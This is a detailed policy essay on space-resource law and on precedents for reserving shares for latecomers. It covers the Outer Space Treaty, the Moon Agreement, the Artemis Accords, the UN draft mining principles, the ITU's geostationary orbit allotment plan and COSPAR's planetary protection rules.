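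Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bans "national appropriation" of outer space and celestial bodies, whether by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. A state can't get title to a crater by planting a flag there or by mining it for fifty years. But the drafters didn't define appropriation or mention the ore inside celestial bodies. They also set no limit on distance, so on its face the ban covers planets around other stars as well as the Moon.

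Article VI makes states internationally responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorise and continually supervise it. Most space lawyers think the ban on *national* appropriation also rules out private claims, though a few people have argued that it doesn't. A state that licensed a private claim to lunar land, or defended one in its courts, would be helping someone do what it may not do itself. The article assigns supervision to "the appropriate State" without defining the term, so a company could shop around for a lenient one.

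Article IX requires states to act with due regard to one another's interests. A state that expects its activities to interfere harmfully with another state's must consult that state first. A state that fears interference may ask for talks, but it cannot veto the activity if the talks fail.

Under Article XVI of the Outer Space Treaty, any party can leave a year after giving written notice. If industry in space doubled every month, a state could grow its industry there about 4,000-fold in its first year outside the treaty. Other governments would have had a year's warning, which is probably too little time to negotiate a replacement, given that UN diplomats have allowed themselves five years just to write non-binding principles on mining.

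Leaving the Outer Space Treaty might not legally free a state from the ban on appropriation, because many lawyers believe the ban has become customary law, which binds even states outside the treaty. But this would matter little to a government that had decided to ignore the ban, since the treaty has no court and no penalties, and visits to another state's base on the Moon depend on reciprocity.

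### The Moon Agreement's unwritten regime

In the 1979 Moon Agreement, negotiators tried to settle the questions about resources that the first treaty had left open. The agreement also covers the other planets and the asteroids, but it does not apply outside the solar system.

Article 11 of the Moon Agreement makes the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind, which means that they belong to no state and must be managed for the benefit of all. Negotiators were applying the same principle to the deep seabed at the time. No state, company or person may own the surface, the subsurface or the resources "in place", and putting equipment on the ground creates no right to own the ground. The parties promise to set up an international regime to govern exploitation once it is "about to become feasible". This regime should share the benefits equitably, with special consideration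 for developing countries and for the countries that helped explore the Moon.

The Moon Agreement is close to interim restraint, because it bars ownership of natural resources "in place" and leaves their division to a later collective decision. But it does not expressly ban mining in the meantime, and the words "in place" suggest that a company might own whatever it had already dug up.

Few states joined, partly because joining meant promising to accept a regime that nobody had written. Western governments and mining firms feared it would resemble the one under negotiation for the seabed, with an international body controlling access and sharing out the proceeds. In the US, the L5 Society, which campaigned for space settlements, lobbied against the agreement. The US, the Soviet Union and China never signed it. Saudi Arabia's withdrawal in January 2024 left 17 parties, none of which can launch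 people into space.

### From free use to ownership

Supporters of space mining argue that whoever extracts ice or metal in space can own it, just as fishing crews own what they catch on the high seas, which no state owns. They can also point to the 382 kg of rock that Apollo astronauts brought back, which the US treats as its property without serious objection from other governments.

In April 2026, American diplomats made the legal case for owning extracted space resources at the legal subcommittee of the UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) in Vienna. Their statement appears in a machine transcript of the meeting, *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. They argued that Article I of the Outer Space Treaty permits states to use space, including by removing material. They also argued that Article II does not limit ownership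 of resources already removed from their place on or below the surface, so a state or a company it licenses may own them.

Russia regards space resources as an integral part of outer space, so that every rule covering space still applies to them after extraction. It objects to countries using their own laws to legalise the appropriation of extracted minerals. Some space lawyers add that a state can't give its companies title to something it doesn't own. On this view, a parliament that decides who owns lunar ice is exercising sovereignty over the Moon. Supporters of these laws answer that the state only recognises ownership of the extracted material and doesn't claim the ground it came from.

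The fishing comparison doesn't settle this, because fish stocks recover if the boats leave enough behind, but a mined ice deposit doesn't grow back. A miner could therefore use up a place without claiming it.

The US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 entitles American citizens and companies to possess, own, transport, use and sell the resources they obtain in space, subject to the country's international obligations. The act disclaims US sovereignty over any celestial body but sets no limit on how much a company may take. Article 1 of Luxembourg's 2017 law allows space resources to be owned. Japan followed with its own law in 2021 and the United Arab Emirates in 2023. The Emirati law covers any company with its headquarters or a subsidiary in the country, according to 80,000 Hours, so a foreign firm could apparently acquire these rights by opening a subsidiary there.

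Canada defended national laws at the April meeting by arguing that they comply with Article VI and are not unilateral, because the article obliges states to authorise and supervise their companies, which requires some kind of legislation. This is a good defence of licensing, but it does not extend to ownership, since a state can license a mine without deciding who owns the ore.

The Artemis Accords extend the American reading to many more countries. In Section 10, the signatories affirm that extracting space resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" under Article II. NASA (2026) welcomed Uzbekistan as the 77th signatory on 19 October 2026. A month earlier, NASA put the total, then 76, at nearly two-thirds of the states that had signed the Outer Space Treaty. The list in Tech Times' *Artemis Accords Update* (2026) did not include Russia or China. It included at least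 11 of the Moon Agreement's 17 parties, whose governments have therefore endorsed both the common heritage of mankind and Section 10.

The Accords are weaker than their number of signatories suggests. They are non-binding and, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70*, apply only to governments' civil activities, not to companies or national security. Some signatories also seem unconvinced about mining. In April, India spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, and conveyed the group's concern about national laws that allow exploitation of celestial bodies. Colombia warned that mining could lead to "de facto appropriation" by whoever has the greatest capacity. Brazil's new space law allows for resource activities, but the government says it will not write detailed rules until there is broad international agreement.

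South Africa argued that national laws and bilateral deals cannot by themselves settle a question that states still dispute. This seems legally right, but companies need permission only from their own governments, so a mine could open long before states settle it.

### The UN's draft principles

The main attempt to settle it is a COPUOS working group on space resources. Bond University's *Report by the Chair to the Legal Subcommittee at its 65th Session* (2026) gives the subcommittee 110 member countries. COPUOS works by consensus, so any one member can block a text. The group is due to finish a set of recommended principles in 2027, according to UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, and the UN General Assembly might then adopt them as a resolution.

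In April 2026 the chair, Steven Freeland, reported that he and the vice-chair would prepare a consolidated draft for circulation by early September. The group would then hold up to six meetings, starting on 24 September, to try to reach consensus by 2027, according to the United Nations transcript.

Freeland and Ahmed's *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, the version from July 2025, shows the disagreements most clearly. It puts wording that the group broadly accepted in one part and wording on which there was no common understanding in another. Even the accepted part has many square brackets around disputed phrases.

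| Draft principle | Broadly accepted in July 2025? | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 2(A) | Yes | All states are free to conduct space resource activities |
| 2(C) | Yes, apart from some bracketed words | These activities must not amount to national appropriation |
| 2(E) | No | Extraction "does not inherently constitute" national appropriation |
| 4(C) | No | States may set up temporary safety zones around their sites |
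| 5(A)(f) | Yes | States must restore affected areas as far as practicable |
| 5(A)(h) | No | States must avoid depleting an area's resources or destroying a celestial body |
| 8(A)(a) | Yes | States must give due regard to countries that can't yet take part but may want to later |

The clause on extraction repeats the language of the Artemis Accords, but it is among the disputed texts, which shows that the Accords have not settled the matter. It was still among them in the next draft, according to Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025).

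Principle 8(A)(a) is the most useful accepted principle for interim restraint because it protects latecomers by requiring due regard for their interests. But it gives them no share, so a state could consider their interests and still take everything.

A bracketed part of the definitions may matter more than any of these. It would exclude satellite orbits, radio spectrum and solar energy from "space resources". Russia wants a broader concept that includes energy. If the narrow version survives, the principles will cover even small amounts of lunar ice but none of the Sun's energy output.

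A disputed list of possible future work includes many of the hardest subjects, such as a body to license mines, ways of sharing benefits, and rules on the ownership of extracted resources. One member has also proposed an international body to ensure compliance, but the group had not yet discussed that proposal in detail. Other delegations want softer text. The UK would replace "shall" with "should" throughout because the principles will not be binding, and the US calls it counterproductive to discuss sharing benefits before anybody has extracted resources on a large scale.

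### A mine, an asteroid and a planet

Suppose a company digs ice from a crater near the Moon's south pole and asks other operators to stay a kilometre away because its machines throw up dangerous dust. The company can own the ice under the American reading, but the safety zone is harder to defend because Article I provides for free access to all areas. The Accords allow such zones if they are temporary and reasonable in size, but Russia objects to them, and Italy wants more detail on how they would stay consistent with free access.

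A safety zone would probably be lawful if it lasted a few weeks and let careful visitors through. If a company used it to keep rivals out until the ice was gone, it would look a lot like occupation, even if the company called it a safety measure the whole time. The problem is worse at the best sites, the ridges near the lunar poles that get sunlight for most of the year, because they are so small that a single zone might cover the useful part of one.

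A company that consumes a whole asteroid raises a different problem, because it leaves nothing for anyone else to visit. An asteroid 100 metres across contains roughly a million tonnes of rock. On the American reading, the company owns each load once it is extracted but never the asteroid itself, so after the last load it owns all the material that made up the asteroid. Principle 5(A)(h) would forbid this if the working group adopted it. The accepted duty to restore mined areas would do little, since nobody can rebuild an asteroid and the duty applies only as far as practicable.

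Consuming one such asteroid would harm almost nobody, and a lawyer could argue that a small rock isn't a celestial body, since the treaty doesn't define the term. But doubling the mass of an asteroid this size about 41 times gives the mass of the entire asteroid belt. If consuming the first asteroid is lawful because nobody has claimed any territory, then consuming the rest of the belt is lawful for the same reason.

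A fleet of self-copying machines could spread across Mercury. Its owner could announce that it claims no territory and that anyone else is welcome to land. But there would soon be nowhere to land, because the machines would cover the surface and turn it into more machines.

The wording of Article II fits this case best of the three. It bans appropriation by use, occupation or any other means, so the lack of a claim should not be a defence. If a company owned the fleet, its government would be responsible for it under Article VI. That should also hold if an AI ran the machines, at least where a company had launched them with its government's permission. The fleet would also end the free access required by Article I.

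The owner could still argue that every machine is equipment made from lawfully extracted metal, since Article VIII of the treaty preserves ownership of objects built on a celestial body. Lawyers could dispute whether that article was meant to cover copies made entirely from local material. On the most permissive reading, the owner could turn an entire planet into equipment and own all of it, even though nobody may own the planet itself. Most governments would probably reject this reading, but under Article IX they could demand only consultation.

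### Two proposed repairs

William MacAskill's clause would make travel beyond the solar system or claims to extrasolar resources conditional on international agreement, but it would have to be part of a legal text. The UN negotiated five space treaties between 1967 and 1979, as its *For All Humanity* (2023) recounts, but has since relied mostly on principles, guidelines and other non-binding texts. In the near term, the obvious place for the clause is the COPUOS principles, where it would not bind anybody but might set a default for later treaties.

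Forethought also suggests using domestic law, which looks promising. Article VI already obliges governments to authorise what their companies do in space, so a legislature could bar its regulators from approving a mission to another star without international agreement. If the US did this, the rule would immediately bind the companies most likely to go first, although Congress could repeal it as easily as it passed it. The rule would have to cover everything a company does in space, not just launches from Earth, because a company could build a self-replicating probe on an asteroid and launch it from there.

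Its drafters would also have to define international agreement, because if two countries were enough, the US and Luxembourg could approve a mission between them. The part about ownership could accidentally weaken existing law. Article II already bars national claims to planets around other stars, so a clause that made claims conditional on agreement might suggest that states could own such planets once enough of them had agreed. A sentence saying that Article II still applies would avoid this.

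The other fix is for governments to agree on what the treaty means. In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill suggests pushing for an international understanding that de facto grabs, or "seizers keepers", are clearly illegal. This would cover the solar system as well as the stars, and governments would not have to amend the treaty. Under the general law of treaties, a later agreement between the parties about a treaty's meaning counts in interpreting it.

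Consistent practice also counts in interpreting the treaty, if it shows that the parties agree on what the treaty means. Each national mining law and each new signature on the Accords therefore adds to the case for free extraction. Objections from Russia, South Africa and others weaken that case, so their speeches in Vienna have some legal effect.

If extraction does not "inherently" amount to appropriation, some extraction still could, and states could compromise by agreeing on when it does. They might say that it does when a miner uses up a large celestial body, keeps others out indefinitely or takes more than a set share of a resource. Ordinary mines would stay legal, so the US would have less reason to object to this than to a ban.

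Some governments already hold similar views. Germany told the subcommittee that limited use of resources to support missions is well grounded in the treaty, while broader activities raise important legal and policy questions. France wants states to extract resources reasonably, taking future generations into account. Neither has proposed a numerical limit, and without one the owner of the fleet on Mercury could call almost any quantity reasonable. The reading would also have to cover sunlight. Otherwise, an actor could surround the Sun with collectors and claim to have extracted nothing.

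## How geostationary orbit positions are reserved for latecomers

Nearly every country already has a reserved share of geostationary orbit. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, keeps a plan that reserves allotments for its members, including many that have never launched anything. Each allotment is an orbital position with radio frequencies attached. The plan dates from 1988, and few countries have used their allotments.

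### One ring above the equator

A satellite 35,786 km above the equator circles Earth in the time Earth takes to rotate once, so it appears fixed in the sky and a dish on the ground can stay pointed at it. Only one orbit, the geostationary orbit, has this property.

The geostationary ring is about 265,000 km long, which leaves plenty of room for the satellites themselves, but radio interference makes positions scarce. If two satellites use the same frequencies for the same region and sit too close together, a dish aimed at one also picks up the other. Under one set of ITU rules, satellites up to 7° apart (more than 5,000 km) are checked for interference with each other. Satellites can sit much closer if they serve different regions or use different frequencies, or if their operators agree on power levels.

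For most frequencies, governments get positions through what ITU calls a "first come, first served" procedure. A government files its plans and then negotiates with others whose satellites might suffer interference. The first to file doesn't own the position, but later filers have to design around its plans. This favoured the US, the Soviet Union and the few others that could build satellites in the 1960s and 1970s. In *Resolution 170 (WRC-19)* (2019), ITU's members accepted that the procedure can restrict and sometimes prevent access, and that developing countries negotiate at a disadvantage because they lack money and expertise.

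### The equatorial countries' claim

In December 1976, Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya and several other countries on the equator claimed the parts of the geostationary orbit above their own territory. Their *Declaration of the First Meeting of Equatorial Countries* (1976), usually called the Bogotá Declaration, required anyone placing a satellite there to get permission first. It gave existing satellites no right to stay, and it declared the parts above the open sea the common heritage of mankind.

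The equatorial countries argued that the Outer Space Treaty's ban on appropriation didn't apply to the geostationary orbit, because the treaty never defined outer space and the orbit exists only because of Earth's gravity. This argument is weak because Earth's gravity also holds the Moon in orbit. Their claim to the orbit also would not have helped poor countries away from the equator, such as Bangladesh.

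Their complaint about the early users was much better. They said that the rich countries had carried out a "technological partition of the orbit", which amounted to national appropriation. Half a century later, Colombia based its 2026 warning about mining on the same complaint.

At a 1977 ITU conference, the equatorial countries formally declared that they were not bound by the conference's decisions about satellites in the segments of geostationary orbit they claimed, according to the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*. Other governments never accepted the claim. In 2015, 17 of them, including the US, Britain and Japan, again refused to recognise it in a joint statement published by the ITU.

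The demand for a fair share was more successful than the claim to sovereignty. The 1977 conference planned positions and channels for satellite television country by country in Europe, Africa, Asia and Oceania. The ITU then considered ordinary communications satellites at a conference with sessions in 1985 and 1988. Many developing countries wanted guaranteed positions, while the countries with satellites feared that reserved positions would go unused.

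As a compromise, the 1985 session agreed that ITU would reserve positions in bands that operators had barely begun to use and leave the busiest bands to negotiation. The early users gave up very little. The 1988 session wrote the plan and adopted a resolution on improving the quality of certain allotments (ITU, 1988), so some countries had evidently received poor positions from the start.

### What Malawi holds

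The plan is Appendix 30B of ITU's Radio Regulations, which bind its member states. ITU's stated aim was "to guarantee in practice, for all countries, equitable access" to the orbit in these frequency bands. Malawi, for example, holds the position at 28° east. Like every other allotment, Malawi's comes with 800 MHz of bandwidth in each direction, as ITU's *Reports called by Resolution 218 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025) sets out:

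| | Ground to satellite | Satellite to ground |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bands | 6.725–7.025 GHz | 4.5–4.8 GHz |
| Higher bands | 12.75–13.25 GHz | 10.7–10.95 and 11.2–11.45 GHz |

Malawi may use these frequencies from this position to serve its own territory, but it must first convert the allotment into an assignment, which is the right to operate a particular satellite network.

Malawi can convert its allotment into an assignment fairly easily if it wants roughly what the plan describes. If it wants a wider beam or more power, it must reach agreement with the governments whose networks or allotments would suffer. ITU then enters the assignment in a register called the List and, according to an ITU tutorial, protects it against systems that others file later. Malawi would have eight years to bring the frequencies into use, a limit also given in Russo's *WRC-19 decisions concerning AP30B*. Malawi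 keeps its allotment even if it never files anything.

Other countries can use the same bands in the meantime. A government may file for an "additional system" that covers far more than its own territory, as long as the system doesn't infringe on the allotments. A country that files for one keeps its own allotment. The plan is designed to keep each allotment's signal at least 21 decibels above the total interference, or about 126 times as strong.

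For years this protection had a serious weakness. If a country didn't answer when ITU asked whether it objected to someone else's system, ITU could treat its silence as "implicit agreement". A regulator with a small staff could easily miss such a letter. By May 2023, the calculated interference in Malawi's higher bands was about eight times as strong as the signal at the worst location, which ITU (2023) attributes to implicit agreement. Malawi's lower bands were still fine. Across all countries, implicit agreement had degraded seven allotments in the lower bands and more than 20 in the higher ones, including those of Burundi, Ethiopia and Zimbabwe. ITU says most allotments have not lost much quality.

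The 2023 World Radiocommunication Conference, where governments revised the Radio Regulations, limited the use of implicit agreement, which treats a country's silence as consent. It also gave countries a way to restore damaged allotments, and two had done so by March 2025. In the separate television plan for Europe, Africa, Asia and Oceania, where most entries had been degraded under implicit agreement, 41 countries obtained new ones. Anyone who wants to degrade an entry in that plan beyond the permitted tolerance now needs explicit consent.

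### Who has used their share

By May 2023, countries had converted 9 of 234 allotments in the lower bands (about 4%) and 15 of about 233 in the higher bands (about 6%), based on the entries ITU marks as converted. Only ten countries had converted any, none of them in Africa. France and its overseas territories accounted for six of the nine lower-band conversions. These figures overstate use, because a country can convert an allotment without launching a satellite.

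The reservation did not keep other users out of the same bands. According to the ITU's resolution, governments made 15 requests to convert allotments and 464 requests for additional systems between January 2009 and November 2019. Of those 464, 424 would have served areas beyond the filing country's territory.

Most countries haven't used their allotments because a communications satellite can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and few countries have enough customers within their own borders to justify one. The plan's technical assumptions are also out of date. It was designed for ground antennas 5.5 metres across in the lower bands and 2.7 metres in the higher ones. ITU acknowledges that these don't match the small terminals now in wide use and can't meet demand for many newer services.

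In 2019, ITU's members created a special procedure to help countries that had no assignment in these bands and had not applied for one. ITU examines such a country's request ahead of others in the queue. If the operator of an existing network ignores the newcomer's request to cooperate, ITU sends two reminders over 45 days and then treats continued silence as a promise not to complain about interference. So under this procedure, the old rule on silence works against established operators. By March 2025, however, ITU had received no requests to use the procedure, so paperwork was probably never small countries' main problem.

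The plan had no allotments for countries that joined ITU after 1988. Nine newer members, including Croatia, Georgia and South Sudan, got allotments after the 2023 conference, according to ITU (2024). Seven others, including Estonia and Timor-Leste, still had none in 2025. Good positions for them get harder to find as more systems fill the orbit. A plan to divide the asteroid belt would have the same problem unless it reserved some of the belt for countries that don't exist yet.

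### Tonga and the paper satellites

A first-come, first-served system also rewards people who file for satellites they may never build. These "paper satellites" cost little to propose, but other governments have to negotiate around them, and a claimed position becomes valuable once somebody else needs it.

Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people, started its satellite venture in 1987 and by 1990 had claimed the last 16 desirable positions linking Asia, the Pacific and the US, according to *Tonga in Space*. It made these claims through the ordinary first-come procedure, not the reserved allotments. Tonga eventually claimed rights to six positions over Asia, and its company, Tongasat, rented three to Chinese companies.

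The operators who complained about this had a point, since Tonga had no satellites and was trying to rent out orbital positions, which nobody is supposed to own. But Tonga had found a way for a poor country to profit from rules that mostly helped rich ones. GlobaLex's *“Paper Satellites” and the Free Use of Outer Space* examines Tonga's filings alongside a similar dispute over Iran's planned Zohreh satellites.

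ITU responded with due-diligence rules, which since 1997 have required governments to name the satellite's manufacturer and the launch company and to give details of the contracts. These rules also cover Appendix 30B filings, according to ITU's *Appendix 30B (Rev.WRC-15)*. ITU charges for processing filings and can cancel those whose sponsors don't pay. It does not treat rights to use a position as perpetual, and they can lapse.

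A government can still hold an orbital position without launching a new satellite. Via Satellite's *Tonga Maneuvers To Save Slot* (2003) reported that Tonga had moved an old satellite to 70° east, and that doubters suspected it was just a placeholder to stop ITU from taking the slot away. ITU later required a geostationary satellite to stay in position for 90 days before its frequencies count as in use, but an operator can meet that test with a borrowed satellite. Deadlines also slip, and in November 2024 the head of ITU's radio bureau pointed to the many requests for more time (ITU, 2024).

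A latecomer can earn some income by leasing out its positions before it has the technology to use them. Matangi Tonga reported that in 2014 Tonga's cabinet agreed to lease two positions to APT, a satellite company, and that a minister expected about $1.2 million a year for 25 years. That is around $12 a year for each Tongan. If countries could lease out their shares of the solar system, many might accept similarly small sums because they had no other use for the shares. By the time they could use them, a few companies might hold most of the shares.

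### Low orbits have no such plan

Satellites in low orbit pass over many countries, so no plan can reserve a fixed position there for a country such as Malawi. A plan to reserve room for latecomers would have to divide something else, such as frequencies, ranges of altitude or the total number of satellites. Governments have not agreed on such a plan. Operators file on a first-come, first-served basis, and a newcomer has to coordinate with the networks that filed before it.

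This gives companies and governments a strong reason to file early and for enormous numbers of satellites. In 2021 Rwanda filed for more than 300,000, far more than anyone had ever launched. Companies now also want low orbits for data centres.

ITU's main answer is a set of milestones that governments agreed in 2019. The operator of a large constellation has seven years from filing to start using its frequencies. Counting from the end of that period, it must deploy 10% of its satellites within two years, half within five and all within seven. If it falls behind, ITU scales back the filing. These rules discourage filings for constellations that are unlikely to be built, but they favor whoever can launch fastest, and a country with no launch industry gets nothing from them. ITU can also extend the deadlines. Canada has asked for another extension of the first milestone for a system called MULTUS,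 and the request is on a 2026 agenda of ITU's Radio Regulations Board.

The ITU has also begun a handbook of best practices for low orbits, which will give advice but won't allocate shares of those orbits. The next World Radiocommunication Conference, in 2027, will consider measures for equitable access by satellites to several bands between 37.5 and 51.4 GHz. It will also consider frequencies for communications on the Moon and between its surface and lunar orbit. The lunar item concerns which kinds of radio service may use a band, and does not by itself reserve anything for countries that reach the Moon later.

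### Sunlight, ore and orbital slots

The geostationary plan shows that a reserved share doesn't have to stand idle. Other users can work around it and, if the rules protect it well, the latecomer can still claim it decades later. Governments could treat sunlight in much the same way, because collecting light this year doesn't reduce next year's supply. They could let an early actor use another country's share on condition that it later moved its collectors out of the way.

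Unlike an orbital position, an asteroid can't be given back once a company has turned it into machines. Latecomers' shares of the asteroid belt would have to stay untouched, as some seabed areas reserved for developing states do. Everyone else would have to give up much more than they do for reserved orbital positions, so a first mover would have more reason to fight the reservation.

A head start also matters less in geostationary orbit than in the asteroid belt, because satellites can't build more satellites. Malawi could wait 30 years and still find a position worth having, while a country that reached the asteroid belt that late might have to ask a far richer actor to move machines already there.

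The ITU has no police, but governments mostly follow its rules because interference usually hurts both sides. An operator that ignores its neighbours may find that its own customers can't get a signal. A company that mined another country's reserved asteroid would not automatically lose anything, so a mining authority would need someone to stop it.

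## Planetary protection as voluntary restraint

For about sixty years, space agencies have cleaned the spacecraft they send to Mars so that microbes from Earth don't take hold there before scientists can look for Martian life. The Outer Space Treaty requires states to avoid "harmful contamination" but doesn't specify how clean a spacecraft must be. That standard comes from the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), a scientific body that can't punish anyone. In its current policy, COSPAR (2026) describes the standard as voluntary and not legally binding.

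Planetary protection comes closest to interim restraint of all the existing rules for space. It limits contamination that nobody could undo, and only for a period of exploration. Agencies have mostly kept to it. But the only benefit of landing a dirty spacecraft is the money saved on cleaning, so the policy has rarely had to restrain anyone with much to gain.

### From a scientific committee to a clean room

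The world's scientific unions set up COSPAR after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957. Its planetary protection panel has 12 members appointed by space agencies and 11 experts, according to Coustenis, Hedman and Doran (2024). Current members include people from the American, Russian, Chinese and Indian space programmes. The panel proposes changes to the planetary protection policy, and COSPAR's Bureau has to approve them.

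The panel worries about contamination in both directions. Microbes carried from Earth could spoil the search for life elsewhere, and material brought back could harm life on Earth. COSPAR therefore sorts missions into five categories by where they go and what they do there:

| Category | Missions | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| I | Any mission to a body that reveals little about the origin of life, such as Mercury | Basic documents, and a flight path that keeps rocket parts away from protected worlds |
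| II | Any mission to a body of interest where contamination is a remote risk, such as Venus or the Moon | A short plan and reports, plus a list of organic materials for Moon landers |
| III | Flybys and orbiters of Mars and, by default, icy worlds | Clean rooms, and either a low chance of crashing or a clean spacecraft |
| IV | Landers on Mars and, by default, icy worlds | Limits on microbes, with partial sterilisation for some missions |
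| V | Missions that bring samples back | Strict containment for samples from Mars, and nothing extra for samples from the Moon |

The limits for Mars landers apply to the number of bacterial spores, the dormant form in which some bacteria survive heat and drought. COSPAR counts a microbe as a spore if it survives 15 minutes at 80°C and then grows in a standard dish within 72 hours. Many microbes won't grow in the dish, so the count is only a proxy for cleanliness.

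Curiosity, the NASA rover launched in 2011, came in well below all three limits for an ordinary lander, by the count its planetary protection team published:

| Measure | Limit | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Spores on and inside the spacecraft | 500,000 | 278,000 |
| Spores on landed surfaces | 300,000 | 56,400 |
| Average spores per square metre | 300 | 22 |

The limit drops to 30 spores on the surface of a lander that looks for living organisms, or that visits a "special region" where microbes from Earth might be able to grow. Engineers can meet this limit for the whole lander or only for the parts that touch the samples or the site.

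COSPAR can't stop a launch, so its policy works only because agencies copy it into their own rules. *NASA Office of Planetary Protection Update and Status* (Benardini, Lalime and colleagues, 2026) describes four layers of NASA rules. A policy directive states the general duty, procedural requirements apply it to robotic missions, a technical standard adds the engineering detail, and a handbook gives advice. NASA project managers have to follow these rules, even though COSPAR's policy itself isn't binding.

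Planetary protection policy binds private missions less strongly when NASA isn't involved. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches and reviews their payloads, and it can consult NASA about contamination. But its authority covers launch and re-entry, and no US agency clearly supervises what a company does on Mars.

### One chance in 10,000, for a limited time

COSPAR's first standard, in the 1960s, required each mission to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing a world of interest to Earth life that could survive and multiply there. This history comes from a September 2026 directive by NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, reproduced in *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman* (Cowing, 2026). According to the directive, COSPAR chose the number simply because it was about the limit of what dry-heat sterilisation could achieve.

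For small risks, the calculation is roughly

P = N × q

Here *N* is the number of microbes aboard and *q* is the chance that a given microbe survives the trip, gets off the spacecraft and reaches somewhere it can grow. A lander with 300,000 spores on its surface would meet the standard only if *q* were below about 1 in 3 billion. With 30 spores, *q* could be as high as 1 in 300,000. Engineers can measure *N* before launch, but *q* depends on how habitable Mars is, which the missions are partly meant to investigate.

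COSPAR then limited how long the strict controls should apply by introducing a "period of biological exploration". According to Isaacman's directive, COSPAR's members expected astronauts to soon follow the robots to Mars and look for life themselves. No astronauts went, and COSPAR later extended the period to 50 years from launch.

The current policy counts the 50 years from the launch of each spacecraft, so a lander launched in 2028 would have to protect Mars until 2078, and the period won't end while missions keep launching. NASA's directive instead refers to an original 50-year period that is now closing. For icy worlds such as Jupiter's moon Europa, COSPAR uses a 1,000-year period that began with this century, so it will end around 3000 however many missions fly. A temporary rule on space resources could become permanent if its period restarted with each new mission.

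The limit of 1 in 10,000 for each mission also doesn't cap the total risk. COSPAR still has a general guideline that the chance of contaminating a planet during the whole period should be no more than 1 in 1,000. Ten missions at the limit would reach that total, and a hundred would bring it to about 1%. Similarly, a rule that let each company take one asteroid wouldn't cap the total number taken.

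### Baked landers and stowaway tardigrades

NASA heated parts of its first Ranger probes to the Moon to sterilise them. Several of the probes failed, and investigators suspected that the heat had damaged the electronics. NASA then stopped heating later probes.

NASA returned to heat sterilization for the two Viking landers, which it launched to Mars in 1975 to look for life. Engineers cleaned each lander to roughly 300,000 surface spores, sealed it in a protective shell and baked it at about 112°C for more than 20 hours. COSPAR's limit of 30 spores assumes the same starting count and a treatment that kills at least 9,999 out of every 10,000 spores. Planetary protection is usually estimated to have cost about a tenth of Viking's budget of roughly $1 billion, because engineers had to design and test nearly every part to survive the heat.

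Viking found a cold, dry surface and no clear sign of life. COSPAR later relaxed its requirements, and most landers since then have needed only to be about as clean as Viking was before it was heat-sterilized. The cost of protection also fell. *Towards Crewed Missions* (Blizovsky, 2026), an article in Hebrew, reports that the European Space Agency (ESA) estimates protection measures at no more than about 5% of the cost of its Rosalind Franklin rover mission and less than 1% for an orbiter it sent to Mars.

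Agencies have also followed the policy in harder cases. NASA steered its Galileo probe into Jupiter in 2003 and Cassini into Saturn in 2017, partly to keep them from hitting moons that might have life. In December 2025 it lost contact with MAVEN, an orbiter at Mars. A Mars orbiter complies if it has at most a 1% chance of hitting the planet in its first 20 years and at most a 5% chance over the next 30, or if it is as clean as a lander. Benardini and colleagues report that MAVEN relied on cleanliness, so it still complied after NASA could no longer steer it. This approach is a useful model for any rule about machines that their owners might lose control of.

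Planetary protection lapsed on the Curiosity mission despite the rover's low spore count. Before launch, engineers opened a sterile box and attached one of the drill bits because they feared the rover might be unable to attach one on Mars. They told NASA's planetary protection officer late in the process, and NASA then barred the rover from places where Earth microbes might grow. This restriction had little effect on the mission, since the landing site wasn't such a place. NASA could impose it only because it employed both the engineers and the officer.

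Beresheet, a private Israeli lander, was a test of the policy on a mission that no space agency ran. It crashed on the Moon in April 2019. Months later, the public learned that it had carried thousands of dried tardigrades, tiny animals that can survive for years without water. The Arch Mission Foundation, an American group that aims to store backups of life and knowledge in space, had a payload on the lander and had put the tardigrades in it. The foundation's co-founder said he hadn't told the company that built the lander. Beresheet had flown on an American rocket after the usual reviews, but regulators can only review what an applicant declares.

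The tardigrades couldn't have grown on the Moon, and COSPAR had no limit on microbes there. It was worrying that somebody could send living animals to another world without telling any government. No government punished anyone for it. In December 2020, the White House published a strategy that asked US agencies to work out how to authorise and supervise private missions that raise contamination risks. COSPAR revised its rules for the Moon in 2021, though scientific interest in polar ice contributed to that change at least as much as the tardigrades did.

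Under the COSPAR policy of 2026, the same payload might still go unnoticed. Missions that land away from the poles have to list propellant residues and other volatile organic materials. Those that land near the poles have to list all organic materials with a total mass above 1 kg, but a few thousand tardigrades weigh far less than a gram. Stricter inventory rules wouldn't have helped much either, because the people who packed the animals chose not to mention them.

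### Rewriting the policy for crews and companies

COSPAR's 2021 planetary protection policy had grown through decades of small changes, so a subcommittee began reorganising it in 2023 (COSPAR, 2024). The Bureau approved the reorganised version in March 2024. Reviewers came from a dozen organisations, including Russian, Chinese and Indian ones, according to NASA's *Restructured COSPAR Planetary Protection Policy Recently Released* (2024). ESA's *New Restructured COSPAR Policy on Planetary Protection Recently Published* says the rewrite did not change the substance of the guidelines.

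The 2026 version changed the substance. It requires protection for every icy world unless a mission's team shows that protection is unnecessary. It uses temperature to define which parts of these worlds matter, because no known organism from Earth can multiply below −28°C. Missions already on their way or in advanced development are exempt, which probably made the change easier to accept, but the same exemption in a mining rule would reward whoever started first.

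Critics want much larger changes. Isaacman's directive says NASA's policies "were designed in a different era" and should rely on models of contamination instead of detailed procedures. It restores the 1 in 10,000 limit for each mission as a baseline, keeps the existing requirements for missions that search for life, and asks for recommendations by December 2026. It also says NASA wants to "further reduce this threshold". Taken literally, that would make the limit stricter, which seems to conflict with the directive's aim of exploring faster.

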